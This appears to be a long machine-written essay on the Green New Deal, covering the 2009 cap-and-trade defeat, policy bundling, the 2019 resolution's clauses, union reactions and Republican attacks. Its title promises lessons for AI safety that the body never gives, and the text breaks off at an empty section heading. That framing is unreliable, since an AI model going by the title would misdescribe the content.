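# The Green New Deal: joining climate policy to progressive economic programs, and what it suggests for AI safety

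## Why climate advocates turned to policy bundling, 2010–2018

The Green New Deal is a program for cutting US greenhouse gas emissions very fast while guaranteeing jobs and widening access to health care, housing and other services. It is named after the New Deal, President Franklin D. Roosevelt's relief and public works programs of the 1930s. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York brought it to Congress as a resolution in February 2019, but the phrase is older. *Why some US Democrats want a 'Green New Deal'* (Hausfather, 2018) finds it in Thomas Friedman's columns in 2007 and a British think tank's work in 2008. Friedman meant caps on emissions and an end to fuel subsidies, according to The Nation's *Why the Best New Deal Is a Green New Deal*. By 2018 left-wing Democratic candidates were using the phrase for a much broader program.

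A narrow bill deals with one problem in a form that both parties might accept, while a broad bill gives more groups a reason to support it and probably more groups a reason to oppose it. US climate advocates backed a fairly narrow bill in 2009. It failed, and the argument over why led many of them to favor a broad one.

Policy bundling means putting measures on different problems into one proposal, so that people must back or reject them together. The simplest form is a single bill. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) gives the example of New York State's Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act of June 2019, which joined climate rules to investment in disadvantaged communities. Campaigners can also bundle in the message alone, by presenting a narrow policy as the answer to several worries.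 Advertisements for the 2009 climate bill, for example, promised "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security." Organizations can also bundle as a movement, when unions, environmental groups and others back each other's causes, even if no bill combines them. The Apollo Alliance tried something like this in 2003, when it sought to unite environmental and labor groups behind a ten-year, $300 billion clean energy effort. Each kind of bundling can happen without the others, as when a union marches for a climate bill that has no labor clause.

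### The party divide before 2019

Bundling can change both how many people support a policy and which people do. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans favor a climate bill. Its sponsors then add a health care measure, and support rises to 80% among Democrats but falls to 40% among Republicans. The partisan gap, which is support among Democrats minus support among Republicans, has grown from 10 to 40 percentage points. If the two parties have equal numbers of voters, overall support has also risen, from 55% to 60%.

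A bill's contents only partly explain these numbers. People also judge a policy by party cues, such as a sponsor or slogan that shows which party backs it. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue in the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* that voters follow their own party's leaders and also react against the other party's. They compared responses to 172 poll questions with news coverage and found that Republican skepticism about climate change was strongly associated with messages from Democratic politicians. That association could have other causes, since conservative groups were campaigning against climate policy in some of the same years. But Merkley and Stecula also ran a survey experiment, in which Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science reported more skeptical views. If they are right, putting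 a famous Democrat's name on a climate plan may reduce Republican support for it, whatever the plan contains.

Americans had split by party over climate well before the Green New Deal resolution, and their representatives split first. In *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) averaged the scores that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives legislators for their votes. The gap between Democrats and Republicans in Congress was 29 points in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. Voters moved later and less far. The partisan gap on whether the country spends too little on the environment stayed at 10 to 15 points from the mid-1990s to 2006. But Merkley and Stecula cite Gallup polls in which the gap on worrying "a great deal" about climate change specifically grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017. *US Partisan Polarization on Climate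 Change* (Egan and Mullin 2023) describes the same pattern in beliefs about whether warming is happening and why, with rising concern among Democrats offsetting a decline among Republicans.

A large partisan gap in a poll from 2019 or later is not by itself evidence that the Green New Deal caused it, because a gap already existed. Only a change from that earlier gap could be evidence of an effect, and even that change might be a continuation of the previous two decades' trend.

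### How cap-and-trade failed

Under a cap-and-trade system, the government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit, lets companies trade them, and lowers the limit over time. Economists had designed the method to use markets, and some large corporations liked it. In 2008 both presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, favored a version. The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of chief executives and large environmental organizations, was the main force behind the bill. Its members knew that Democrats from coal and oil states would be reluctant, so they counted on business allies to bring in Republicans.

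The House passed the resulting Waxman–Markey bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. More than one in six House Democrats voted no, Egan and Mullin point out, so the bill needed its few Republican supporters. Passing a bill in the Senate was harder because opponents can block most bills that lack 60 votes. Earlier cap-and-trade bills that McCain co-sponsored had drawn only 43 votes in 2003 and 38 in 2005. This time McCain and other Republicans who had seemed supportive backed away, and the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up in July 2010 without a floor vote.

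Skocpol argued that USCAP had built an insider bargain without organized popular support. Companies in the coalition could hedge by helping to write the bill while belonging to trade associations that lobbied against it. The environmental groups were fully committed to the deal, so they kept making concessions. Ordinary people were mainly an audience for advertising that promoted climate action in general and told them little about the bill. In the summer of 2009, activists from the Tea Party, a conservative movement with hundreds of local groups, crowded into legislators' town hall meetings to denounce the bill. Advocates had almost nobody ready to turn up to support it. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* describes them as relaxing after the House vote.

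Her main evidence is a comparison with health care reform, which the same Congress passed. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community groups, had begun organizing in 2008, before Obama took office. With a budget of about $47 million, it built networks across dozens of states. It demanded a public insurance plan, which was near the left edge of what Congress might accept. After the plan was dropped, the coalition kept pressing House Democrats to vote yes. Climate advocates were also well funded. One campaign, Clean Energy Works, reportedly spent about $50 million on mass advertising during the Senate debate, roughly as much as the health coalition's entire budget.

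The comparison rests on only two campaigns, though, and they differed in more than their organizing. Health care had long been a Democratic priority. Reformers also got their final compromises through the Senate by budget reconciliation, which lets it pass tax and spending measures by simple majority. The climate bill never got past the 60-vote bar, and In These Times' *Giant Green Steps* quotes the journalist David Roberts, who thought this was simply why it died. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) reports on a symposium where Mary Anne Hitt of the Sierra Club blamed the coal lobby. Skocpol grants that the Senate's rules and regional divisions among Democrats can account for the defeat. Her stronger claim is about the next attempt. She argues that Republican leaders would keep refusing insider deals, so only organized pressure from states and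 districts could change the votes.

The activist Bill McKibben accepted this, but in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* he judged the insiders' attempt worth making because lobbying in Washington had produced most environmental change since the 1970s.

Skocpol suggested cap-and-dividend, in which the government sells emissions permits and returns most of the money to citizens as equal checks. A 39-page bill along these lines, introduced in 2009 by one Democratic and one Republican senator, would have paid a family of four about $1,100 a year. The benefit came from the permit sales, with no job program or health plan attached. Advocates of the Green New Deal shared her view that climate policy needed a popular base, but they proposed a much larger package to build it.

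### The case for breadth and the case against

Climate advocates reasoned that few people would call their senator about a benefit they couldn't identify. Cutting a ton of carbon dioxide helps billions of people very slightly, many of them not yet born, while the cost can appear on next month's energy bill. Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy* (2013) contrasts the "abstract promise" of less future damage with the immediate reward of a dividend check.

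Jobs, health insurance and housing reach particular people within a few years. Those people know what they have received and may defend the law that provided it. Skocpol cites Social Security, the US public pension, whose recipients have voted and lobbied for decades to keep it. The strength of this effect depends on the benefit. She warned that green jobs for *some* people in the future would not calm a majority worried about energy prices now. A job guarantee, a government promise of a paid job to anyone who wants one, is at least offered to everybody, but it also remains a promise until Congress funds it.

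Added benefits are also meant to bring in groups that would otherwise stay out. Skocpol notes that environmentalism had a reputation for appealing mostly to white, educated, upper-middle-class people. Bergquist and colleagues describe bundling as an attempt to mobilize people who may not think of themselves as environmentalists. Labor-aligned Democrats had been among those resisting Waxman–Markey, so a package with wage standards and union jobs might gain votes even if it persuaded no Republicans. But it might not win those Democrats over, because a union whose members work in coal plants may prefer those jobs to any guarantee of new ones.

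The last part of the argument is the idea of expanding the scope of a conflict, for which Bergquist and colleagues cite the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. A fight over emissions permits attracts companies, specialists and lobbyists. Advocates who are losing among them can try to make the fight about something more people care about, and the people who join may tip the balance. But newcomers may also join the other side, and the Tea Party widened the conflict too in 2009, by turning a permit system into a fight over taxes and government power.

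Critics of bundling argue that each added item also adds opponents. Someone who wants clean electricity may dislike a federal job guarantee. Bergquist and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy could alienate centrists or conservatives. In Green Building Advisor's *Green New Deal*, a critic who also worries about climate denial complains that the plan mixes an energy transformation with unrelated social goals.

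Whether bundling gains or loses public support depends on how voters judge a package. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 60 want a climate measure, 55 want a job guarantee and 40 want both. A bundle of the two would get 40 votes if voters back it only when they like every part, fewer than either measure alone, but 75 if they back it whenever they like at least one part. Real voters are presumably somewhere in between and care about some parts much more than others, which is why researchers later turned to survey experiments. Even a good estimate of how many people support a bundle would leave out how strongly they support it. A bundle could lose many lukewarm supporters, gain fewer but better organized ones, and have a better chance in Congress as a result.

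Another disagreement is over how much Republican support mattered by 2018. If no Republican senators were going to vote for a serious climate bill anyway, a bundle that repelled them did little harm. But Egan and Mullin observe that US policies generally need both parties' agreement to last as well as to pass. President Trump, for example, had overturned many of Obama's climate rules.

### The blueprint and the sit-in

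In September 2018 the left-wing think tank Data for Progress published a 40-page plan for a Green New Deal, written by Greg Carlock, Emily Mangan and Sean McElwee, according to The Daily Dot. They called for 100% clean electricity by 2035 and net-zero emissions from US energy use by 2050. They also claimed that the program could create 10 million jobs, a figure that Common Dreams (2018) repeated. Data for Progress' *Biden's Updated Climate Agenda has the Markings of a Green New Deal* later described the premise as an emerging consensus on the left that the climate, jobs and justice crises are "inextricably intertwined." This could be true even if addressing them in one program lost votes.

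Two months later the idea became national news. On November 13, a week after Democrats won the House, about 200 activists protested at the office of the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi (Associated Press, 2018). The Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, organized the protest, and Ocasio-Cortez, elected but not yet in office, joined it. Police arrested 51 people, according to Democracy Now!'s *Police Arrest 51 Activists Demanding Climate Action from Pelosi* (2018). Pelosi had already promised to revive a House committee on climate change, but the activists wanted a committee with a much broader mandate.

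Ocasio-Cortez's website carried the proposal, *Draft Text for Proposed Addendum to House Rules for 116th Congress*. Fifteen members would write a ten-year national plan by January 1, 2020, and draft legislation by March 1, so that both would be ready if voters elected a Democratic president and Congress that November. The plan would aim for 100% renewable power and include a job guarantee, along with "additional measures such as basic income programs, universal health care programs." In the attached questions and answers, the drafters defended this breadth mostly on practical grounds. They wrote that regulation and carbon taxes might have been enough decades earlier, but the country now needed more public investment than private companies could match. They also argued that existing committees, which each controlled part of the problem, would produce piecemeal answers. These are fair reasons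 to plan energy, transport, industry and job training together, but they give much less support to a basic income, which a country could adopt or reject without changing its power plants.

Few House Democrats supported the committee at first. Hausfather counted 18 of 235 on December 3, while others preferred to seek bipartisan measures that the current Congress could pass. Later that month, the Sunrise Movement (2018) brought over 1,000 young people to congressional offices, where police arrested 143. The group claimed more than 22 endorsements. House leaders nevertheless "gutted" the proposal, according to Naked Capitalism's *AOC's Green New Deal as Policy* (2019).

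Republicans attacked the Green New Deal before there was a resolution to vote on. The Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Green New Deal* (2018), dated December 11, dismissed the job guarantee as "make-work" that would hurt private business. Critics of bundling would expect such an attack on an item added to climate policy. But the same paper also put the cost of all-renewable electricity at $7 trillion and called the ten-year target impossible, so Republicans would probably have campaigned against an energy-only plan too.

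## What the February 2019 resolution joined together

After House leaders weakened the proposed committee, Ocasio-Cortez and Markey put its program into a resolution and introduced it in both chambers on February 7, 2019. The House version, *H. Res. 109* (2019), and the Senate version, *S. Res. 59* (2019), have the same text.

In the resolution's opening findings, the sponsors cite two scientific reports from late 2018 and state that the world must cut greenhouse gas emissions by 40 to 60% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050. (Net zero means that people remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they still emit.) They describe falling life expectancy, four decades of wage stagnation and the greatest income inequality since the 1920s as "related crises," and say that climate change has made existing injustices worse. They also credit Roosevelt's New Deal and the mobilization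 for World War II with building a large middle class, but note that many people never benefited.

The resolution then sets five goals: net-zero emissions through a fair transition, millions of well-paid jobs, investment in infrastructure and industry, a clean and healthy environment, and justice for a long list of disadvantaged groups. It calls for a ten-year national mobilization of 14 projects to reach them. The next clause covers consulting unions, communities and businesses, and is followed by 15 further requirements.

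Since the November draft, the sponsors had dropped basic income and changed the target from 100% renewable power to 100% "clean, renewable, and zero-emission" power. They kept the job guarantee and health care.

### Sorting the clauses

The table sorts the resolution's 14 projects (2A to 2N) and 15 requirements (4A to 4O), labeled by their place in the text. Five fit neither decarbonization nor social policy, so they have their own row.

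| Group | Clauses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Decarbonization | Low-emission infrastructure (2B), clean power (2C), grids (2D), buildings (2E), manufacturing (2F), farming (2G), transport (2H), carbon storage in soil and forests (2J), other emission sources (2M), technology exchange with other countries (2N), counting the full costs of emissions (4B), clean energy research (4D) | 12 |
| Adaptation, conservation and cleanup | Disaster resilience (2A), harm from pollution and climate change (2I), ecosystems (2K), hazardous waste sites (2L), public lands and waters (4L) | 5 |
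| Measures tied to the transition | Public capital for the mobilization (4A), training and education (4C), investment in communities that may struggle (4E), local participation (4F), union jobs in the mobilization and wage and benefit parity for affected workers (4G), trade and procurement rules (4K) | 6 |
| General social or economic policy | Job guarantee (4H), union rights (4I), labor standards at all employers (4J), Indigenous consent and land rights (4M), protection from monopolies (4N), health care, housing, economic security and other basic needs (4O) | 6 |

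Some of these placements are debatable. Clause 4C covers training for new industries, but it also offers higher education to everyone in the country. The trade rules in 4K are partly ordinary industrial policy, since the sponsors wanted to keep jobs as well as pollution from moving overseas. Moving both clauses would raise the last group from six to eight. Indigenous consent matters a great deal to anyone building a transmission line across tribal land, and moving 4M alone to the transition group would lower the count to five. Even the decarbonization clauses include social aims, such as universal access to clean water in 2B and healthy food in 2G.

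Jerry Taylor, president of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank that wants strong climate policy, put the mix at ten parts New Deal to one part climate in *An Open Letter to Green New Dealers*. That ratio is wrong as a count of clauses, because 17 of the 29 concern emissions or the environment. Taylor would have a better case if he meant the size of the commitments, because a count gives a grid upgrade the same weight as health care for the whole population.

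### What the sponsors left open

The Hill's *Ocasio-Cortez, Markey reintroduce Green New Deal resolution* describes the measure as an expression of congressional sentiment rather than a law. A simple resolution like this one needs only one chamber's approval, and even then it creates no program and spends no money. H. Res. 109 would have recorded "the sense of the House of Representatives" that the federal government has a duty to create a Green New Deal. Members could sign it to show where they stood, and the drafters of later bills could work from it. Anyone who signed accepted the entire list of commitments, but Congress could still legislate on them one at a time, so solar farms would not have had to wait for a health care law.

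This form let the sponsors postpone hard choices. The text has no cost estimate, budget or tax. Under 4A the government would supply capital through grants and public banks, and the public would get ownership stakes in return, but the sponsors didn't say where the government would find the money. (Outside estimates of the total soon became campaign material.)

The resolution didn't settle carbon pricing either. Clause 4B would have the government take into account "the complete environmental and social costs" of emissions. A carbon tax would do that, and so might a rule that agencies count climate damage before they approve a pipeline, so supporters of either policy could sign. The text never mentions nuclear power. The phrase "zero-emission" seems to leave room for it, but a member who opposed nuclear plants could still read the phrase as a call for wind and solar.

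The timetable is clear in some places and loose in others. For transport, farming and industry, the sponsors wanted cuts "as much as is technologically feasible," which could mean almost anything. The clause on electricity has no such qualifier. Political Wire quotes the columnist Jonathan Chait, who complained that experts had called for zero emissions from electricity by 2050 and the Green New Deal moved this up to 2030. He thought this was a more serious problem than the fact sheet that Ocasio-Cortez's office released and then withdrew.

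The Economist's *Utopia now* objected that voters deserved more explanation of how the country would reach the plan's goals, but conceded that the plan excited people in a way that papers on cap-and-trade never had. The plan's vagueness probably helped to excite people, and it made signing easier, but it caused trouble with unions, which wanted to know what would happen to particular jobs.

### The sponsors' reasons for each link

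Workers who lose their jobs to decarbonization, such as miners whose coal mines would close, have a direct claim on the program that displaces them. Representative Andy Levin of Michigan said he signed so that coal miners, pipefitters, boilermakers and auto workers would have a seat at the center of the table (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez, Markey Reintroduce Green New Deal Resolution*, 2021).

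Ocasio-Cortez extended this reasoning to health care and wages. In a presidential debate in July 2019, John Hickenlooper, a former governor of Colorado, called the promise of public jobs a "distraction." She replied that the plan would leave no community behind, listing job transitions for miners, labor rights, health care and wages (The Washington Times, 2019). Her argument has some merit, because many Americans get health insurance through their employer, and a miner who loses a job may lose coverage too. But this is a reason to insure miners, while the resolution's health care clause covers everybody.

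The sponsors based the equity clauses on the finding that climate change and pollution do the most harm to poor communities, communities of color and other disadvantaged groups. If these groups suffer most, there is a case for investing in them first. Housing also has a practical link to climate policy, since the plan would upgrade every building in the country anyway. The link to monopolies is the weakest, because the findings don't mention market concentration and clause 4N promises fair competition to "every businessperson" without referring to energy.

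The sponsors also made a more general argument based on scale. They described a mobilization larger than any since World War II as "a historic opportunity" to create jobs, spread prosperity and counteract injustice. On this view, a government that is going to rebuild much of the economy should decide at the same time who benefits. Emptywheel's *The Politics of the Green New Deal* (2019) makes a defensive version of the argument, that the purpose is to keep the burdens of climate change, and of the response to it, from falling on the working class. Both arguments depend on a mobilization happening, so they are weaker if the added clauses make Congress less likely to approve one.

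### The job guarantee

The job guarantee is the clearest test of these arguments because it is very large and only partly about climate. The Conversation's *Green New Deal critics can't see the forest for the trees* traces the idea to economists such as Pavlina Tcherneva. The government would pay for work like insulating homes or restoring damaged land, so a laid-off oil worker could get another job. It also fits the older idea of a "just transition," under which society looks after people who lose fossil fuel jobs.

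Supporters also wanted a job guarantee to help people who already had jobs. An employer whose staff can leave for a decent public job has to offer something comparable. Nonsite's *Jobs for All* argues that this would push private employers to raise wages, and Dollars & Sense's *A Green Job Guarantee* (2019) argues that it would shift power in the labor market toward workers. The same article quotes an opponent, Max Gulker of the free-market American Institute for Economic Research, who claimed that a guarantee would cost more in two years than the entire New Deal did, in today's dollars.

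The sponsors specified a "family-sustaining wage" but gave no figure. The economist Dean Baker estimated that a job guarantee paying $15 an hour with health benefits would attract at least 20 million people and perhaps 30 million, according to Common Dreams (2019). At full-time hours, the wages alone would total roughly $620 billion to $940 billion a year. Only about 6 million Americans were unemployed in early 2019, so most of these people would have come from other jobs or outside the labor force.

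A job guarantee could make decarbonization harder. Upgrading every building and rebuilding the grid would take an enormous number of workers. If the guarantee draws people out of private jobs, some will leave the contractors who are supposed to do this work, and those contractors will have to pay more or build more slowly. The government could assign its own recruits to the work instead, but most of them wouldn't be electricians, and many would live far from the sites. The objection has much less force in a recession, when contractors can hire without taking workers from one another.

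A guarantee may also be unnecessary. The Economic Policy Institute's *How to think about the job creation potential of green investments* concludes that in the long run green investment mostly replaces dirty energy jobs with clean energy jobs, with little net effect on employment. If so, decarbonization wouldn't cause mass unemployment, and the losses would be concentrated in particular trades and towns. Clause 4G already covers those workers. People who want full employment for its own sake could instead support enough public spending to push unemployment down to 1 or 2%, an option discussed in the Common Dreams article. The economist William Vickrey associated that level with genuine full employment.

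The guarantee might still be worth having for its effect on wages alone. But the main argument for it is that it would help workers in general, and a climate bill could protect miners without it.

### Objections from people who wanted climate action

Taylor thought that even arguing for the link did damage. Supporters said that decarbonization would disrupt the economy so much that the government had to guarantee everybody a job. In the passage Emptywheel quotes, he replied that this "validates and amplifies misplaced conservative objections to rapid decarbonization." Advocates of climate policy now appeared to agree with opponents who had been telling voters for years that it would wreck the economy.

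Emptywheel responds by asking why a complex carbon pricing plan would be any easier to pass, since fossil fuel companies would fight a serious carbon tax too. This is a fair reply after the defeat of cap-and-trade, but it only shows that both approaches would be hard to pass.

Other critics, such as Slaughter and Rees in *The Green New Deal and AOC*, called the aims for jobs and security laudable but asked what they had to do with climate change. David Roberts, who had praised the plan, still called some of the added items "eyebrow-raising doozies," according to The New York Times' *One Cheer for the Green New Deal*.

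Some of the disagreement was about what climate policy is for. The law professor Monast (2020) identifies unresolved conflicts over its roles as technology policy, social justice policy and fiscal policy, which will shape what comes next. In Noahpinion (2019), the economics writer Noah Smith proposed an alternative that concentrated on developing technology and helping other countries use it, because the United States produces only part of global emissions. His plan included progressive taxes but no job guarantee or basic income, which he considered open-ended commitments that threatened the budget.

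Some specialists criticized the resolution, but others welcomed it. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Green New Deal Resolution Pushes Congress to Act on Climate* (2019), the group's president, Ken Kimmell, called it bold, equitable and science-based.

### Unions for and against

Five days after the resolution was introduced, Volcovici (2019) reported for Reuters, in *Labor unions fear Democrats' Green New Deal poses job threat*, that unions were withholding support from a plan they thought could kill jobs. They did so even though the sponsors had written labor provisions throughout the text, including consultation with unions, prevailing wages and a stronger right to organize. If adding benefits for a group wins its support, unions should have been the easiest group to win over.

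Terry O'Sullivan, president of the Laborers' International Union of North America (LIUNA), a construction union with half a million members, had denounced the Green New Deal on the first day. O'Sullivan (2019), in *LIUNA on the Green New Deal*, called the added proposals "laudable" and pointed out that his union had long fought for them. He objected that the sponsors had attached them to a climate plan he considered a fantasy, so that they would "all go down on a sinking ship." Taylor had the opposite worry, that the added proposals would sink climate policy.

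He also claimed that the resolution would ban all fossil fuels and require every car to be electric. The text does neither, although a grid with 100% zero-emission power could use little of the natural gas he wanted as a bridge fuel.

O'Sullivan also worried about infrastructure spending, which employs his members. One part of clause 2B would ensure that any infrastructure bill in Congress addressed climate change. This would give climate advocates leverage, since both parties wanted roads and bridges, but a construction union might lose a bill it had been waiting for. He predicted that the package would make an infrastructure bill impossible, according to The Hill's *Union leader says Green New Deal would make infrastructure bill 'absolutely impossible'*. Congress did pass a large infrastructure law in 2021, without the rest of the Green New Deal.

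A letter of March 8, 2019 from the Energy Committee of the AFL-CIO (2019), the largest US labor federation, was milder. The presidents of the mine workers' and electrical workers' unions signed it, and eight other labor organizations were listed below them, including the Steelworkers, LIUNA and North America's Building Trades Unions. The presidents agreed that doing nothing was "not an option" and favored investment in solar, wind, nuclear power and carbon capture. But they found the resolution "far too short on specific solutions" for their members' jobs and its promises "not achievable or realistic." Like O'Sullivan, they didn't want climate policy to delay an infrastructure bill. The Day's headline, *AFL-CIO criticizes Green New Deal, calling it 'not achievable or realistic'*, attributed the criticism to the whole federation, though the two presidents wrote only on the committee's behalf.

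The mine workers and other energy unions also doubted that the plan would move their members into new jobs. Our Daily Planet quotes a Vox report that found no mechanism to fund the guaranteed jobs and no details of their pay or location. Supporters replied, according to The Intercept (2019), that retrofitting buildings and constructing renewable energy projects would raise blue-collar wages. That might well be true for construction workers as a whole, but a pipeline welder could still end up worse off.

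Most of the endorsements came from elsewhere. The Service Employees International Union announced in a June 6 press release that it was the first national union to back the plan (SEIU, 2019). Its members work in places like hospitals, schools and offices, where decarbonization threatens few jobs. In its resolution, SEIU praised the chance to unite the fights for environmental, racial and economic justice, which is close to the sponsors' own argument for a broad plan. SEIU was also outside the AFL-CIO, having helped form a rival coalition in 2005, as pv magazine's *Green New Deal secures support from its first national-level US labor union* (2019) explains.

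The Association of Flight Attendants endorsed the plan the same month, even though its members depend on an industry that burns a lot of fuel. United Electrical followed in August and became the first industrial union to endorse it, according to Common Dreams' *United Electrical Becomes First US Industrial Union* (2019). Some local branches broke with their national leaders. Local 103 of the electrical workers in Boston, which has more than 6,000 members, supported the idea, while the national union's president signed the letter against the resolution. The Labor Network for Sustainability also lists endorsements from labor councils in San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego.

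The broad labor clauses appealed to some unions, but mainly to those with less to lose. The unions whose opposition had mattered in the cap-and-trade fight wanted protection for specific jobs, which a general right to organize did not provide.

### Sponsors and later versions

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House resolution with 67 cosponsors, far more than the 18 Democrats who had supported the committee in early December. Including her, it eventually had 102 sponsors, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HR109* (2019). They made up less than half of the party's House members. The resolution covered so many subjects that it was referred to 11 committees, and it did not advance beyond them. In the Senate, Markey began with 11 cosponsors, six of whom sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. LegiScan's *US SR59* (2019) gives a final count of 14 Democrats and one independent.

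The sponsors tried again in April 2021. They kept every general social and economic clause, including the job guarantee, and strengthened the labor language. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 166* (2021) lists "union jobs" among its goals, where the original had only "jobs." Affected workers would get "direct replacement of lost wages, health care, retirement, and other benefits" instead of the vaguer "wage and benefit parity." The sponsors also replaced the net-zero goal with one of cutting emissions enough to keep warming under 1.5 degrees Celsius. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 319* (2023) repeats these changes.

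More specific promises to workers didn't win over the energy and construction unions. *Markey and Ocasio-Cortez Reintroduce Green New Deal Resolution* (2023), from Senator Edward Markey's office, lists the flight attendants and United Electrical as endorsers, but none of the ten organizations on the 2019 letter. Support in Congress also hardly changed. LegiScan's *US HR332* (2021) shows 105 Democrats backing the 2021 House version, and ProPublica's *H.RES.319* (2023) counts 96 cosponsors two years later. No Republican backed any of the three House versions.

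Meanwhile the sponsors had begun to divide the package. By 2023 they and their allies had written ten separate Green New Deal bills, on subjects such as public housing, cities and schools. Markey and Representative Ro Khanna reintroduced one of them, on health, in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Ro Khanna's *Khanna, Markey Reintroduce Green New Deal for Health* (2026), the bill would put $130 billion over five years into community health centers and authorize $100 billion in grants to help medical facilities withstand climate disasters, with prevailing wages for the workers. The U.S. Senate's *Green New Deal for Public Schools Act* (2026) followed two days later. Each bill still joins climate policy to other goals, but with separate bills a senator can vote for safer hospitals without also endorsing a job guarantee.

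## How Republicans used the Green New Deal, 2019–2021

### The withdrawn fact sheet

In the first weeks, Republicans attacked a fact sheet about the resolution more than the resolution itself. Ocasio-Cortez's office gave one version to news outlets and posted another on her website around the time of the launch, then took the post down. FactCheck.org's *The Facts on the ‘Green New Deal’* traces the best-known attacks to these documents. The free-market writer Robert Bradley (2019) preserved the web version in *“Green New Deal FAQ” (the infamous AOC post for posterity)* so that people could keep mocking it.

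In one passage, the drafters explained that the goal was net-zero emissions instead of zero because they weren't sure they could "fully get rid of farting cows and airplanes that fast." This was a reason for letting some of both remain after ten years, though it also suggested that the drafters would have liked them gone. Another passage called for so much high-speed rail that air travel would stop being necessary, and a third promised economic security to people "unable or unwilling to work." The resolution itself doesn't mention cows, planes, or people who don't want a job.

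On February 9 President Trump tweeted that the plan would "permanently eliminate all Planes, Cars, Cows, Oil, Gas & the Military." Three days later Representative Liz Cheney of Wyoming said it would outlaw plane travel and gasoline. Senator John Barrasso, also of Wyoming, predicted the end of cheeseburgers and milkshakes. FactCheck.org rated Trump's tweet false. The claim about the military had no basis in the resolution or the fact sheets. It may have come from a Green Party plan with the same name, which would cut military spending by at least half.

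Ocasio-Cortez's team handled the problem badly. An adviser, the law professor Robert Hockett, told Fox News that the "unwilling to work" line came from a doctored copy. A doctored copy existed, but the line was in the real one, and Hockett later admitted his mistake. Her chief of staff then said the office had accidentally published an unfinished draft. In late March, Ocasio-Cortez was still explaining on MSNBC that a staffer "had a very bad day at work" (Washington Free Beacon, 2019).

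Some conservatives replied that the resolution promised much the same things in more polite language. The Daily Caller News Foundation noted that the resolution calls for "economic security for all people of the United States" and for lower emissions from ranching. The point about economic security is reasonable, because "all people" includes those who choose not to work. The point about ranching is weaker, because the sponsors proposed to work with ranchers and to cut pollution only as far as technology allowed.

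The fact sheet also contained an argument for bundling that the resolution lacks. It said the environmental plan included universal health care because the country couldn't move workers into new industries if they were afraid to leave a job that insured them, a problem economists call job lock. This is a better reason for covering everybody than the hardship of laid-off miners, because the mobilization would also need to recruit people whose current jobs were safe. The office withdrew this argument along with the passage about cows.

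### The votes that Republicans wanted

Trump wrote in the same tweet that it was "very important for the Democrats to press forward" with their plan, according to PolitiFact's *Seven questions about Green New Deal*. Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, soon announced a vote on the plan. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told him to "go for it."

Markey's resolution expressed only the sense of the Senate. McConnell wrote his own version, a joint resolution that would have made the Green New Deal "the policy of the United States." Inside Climate News' *Senate's Green New Deal Vote* explains that under Senate rules he could skip committee hearings only by making the measure binding. Skipping them spared Republicans a series of experts testifying about climate change.

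On March 26 the Senate voted on whether to end debate on taking up the measure, a step that required 60 votes. No senator voted yes, 57 voted no and 43 answered "present." The no votes came from all 53 Republicans, three Democrats (Doug Jones of Alabama, Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona) and the independent Angus King of Maine, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record. Everyone else in the Democratic caucus, including Markey, voted present.

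Democrats called the vote a sham because Republicans had brought the measure to the floor to defeat it, without hearings or amendments. They also voted "present" to avoid a fight within the party, according to Washington Post reporting summarized in *Senate Votes 0–57 to Rebuff Green New Deal* (Dawid, 2019). Only about a third of the caucus had sponsored Markey's resolution, and Senator Ben Cardin of Maryland admitted during the debate that the plan would not have consensus in the Senate. A yes or no vote would have committed each senator to a position on everything from power grids to guaranteed jobs. But by voting "present," the sponsors gave their opponents another line of attack, and Bradley was soon pointing out that the plan had received zero votes.

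Republican speakers made good use of the added programs. John Cornyn of Texas said the name was misleading because the plan also covered Medicare for All, free college and guaranteed jobs, and he suggested adding "free beer and pizza." Barrasso quoted the letter from the AFL-CIO's energy committee and attributed it to the whole federation of 12.5 million workers. The failure to win over the energy unions thus gave Republicans an argument to use on the Senate floor. But Barrasso spent much of his speech on energy, arguing that the country couldn't get all its power from carbon-free sources in ten years, that an all-renewable grid would collapse and that the United States produced only 13% of global emissions.

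That afternoon, Democrat Tom Carper of Delaware also asked the Senate to adopt a much narrower resolution stating that climate change is real, that people contribute to it, and that Congress should act. Barrasso's objection alone blocked it. A few minutes later, Schumer asked him whether he believed those three things, and he said yes to each. Schumer claimed that McConnell's plan was backfiring because Republicans were finally admitting the problem. Barrasso replied that he had held these views for years, so his answers are poor evidence that the Green New Deal changed anyone's mind.

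House Republicans wanted a vote too, but Pelosi controlled the schedule. They hoped to put Democrats on record and expose their divisions, according to Roll Call's *House Republicans dig out another procedural tool to pressure Democrats* (2019). On May 1 Jody Hice of Georgia filed a discharge petition, which forces a measure to the floor if 218 members sign. He needed about 20 Democrats and hoped to get them from the plan's 92 cosponsors, he told The Hill in *House Republican moves to force vote on Green New Deal*. Those cosponsors had little reason to help him embarrass their colleagues, and the House never voted.

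### Where $93 trillion came from

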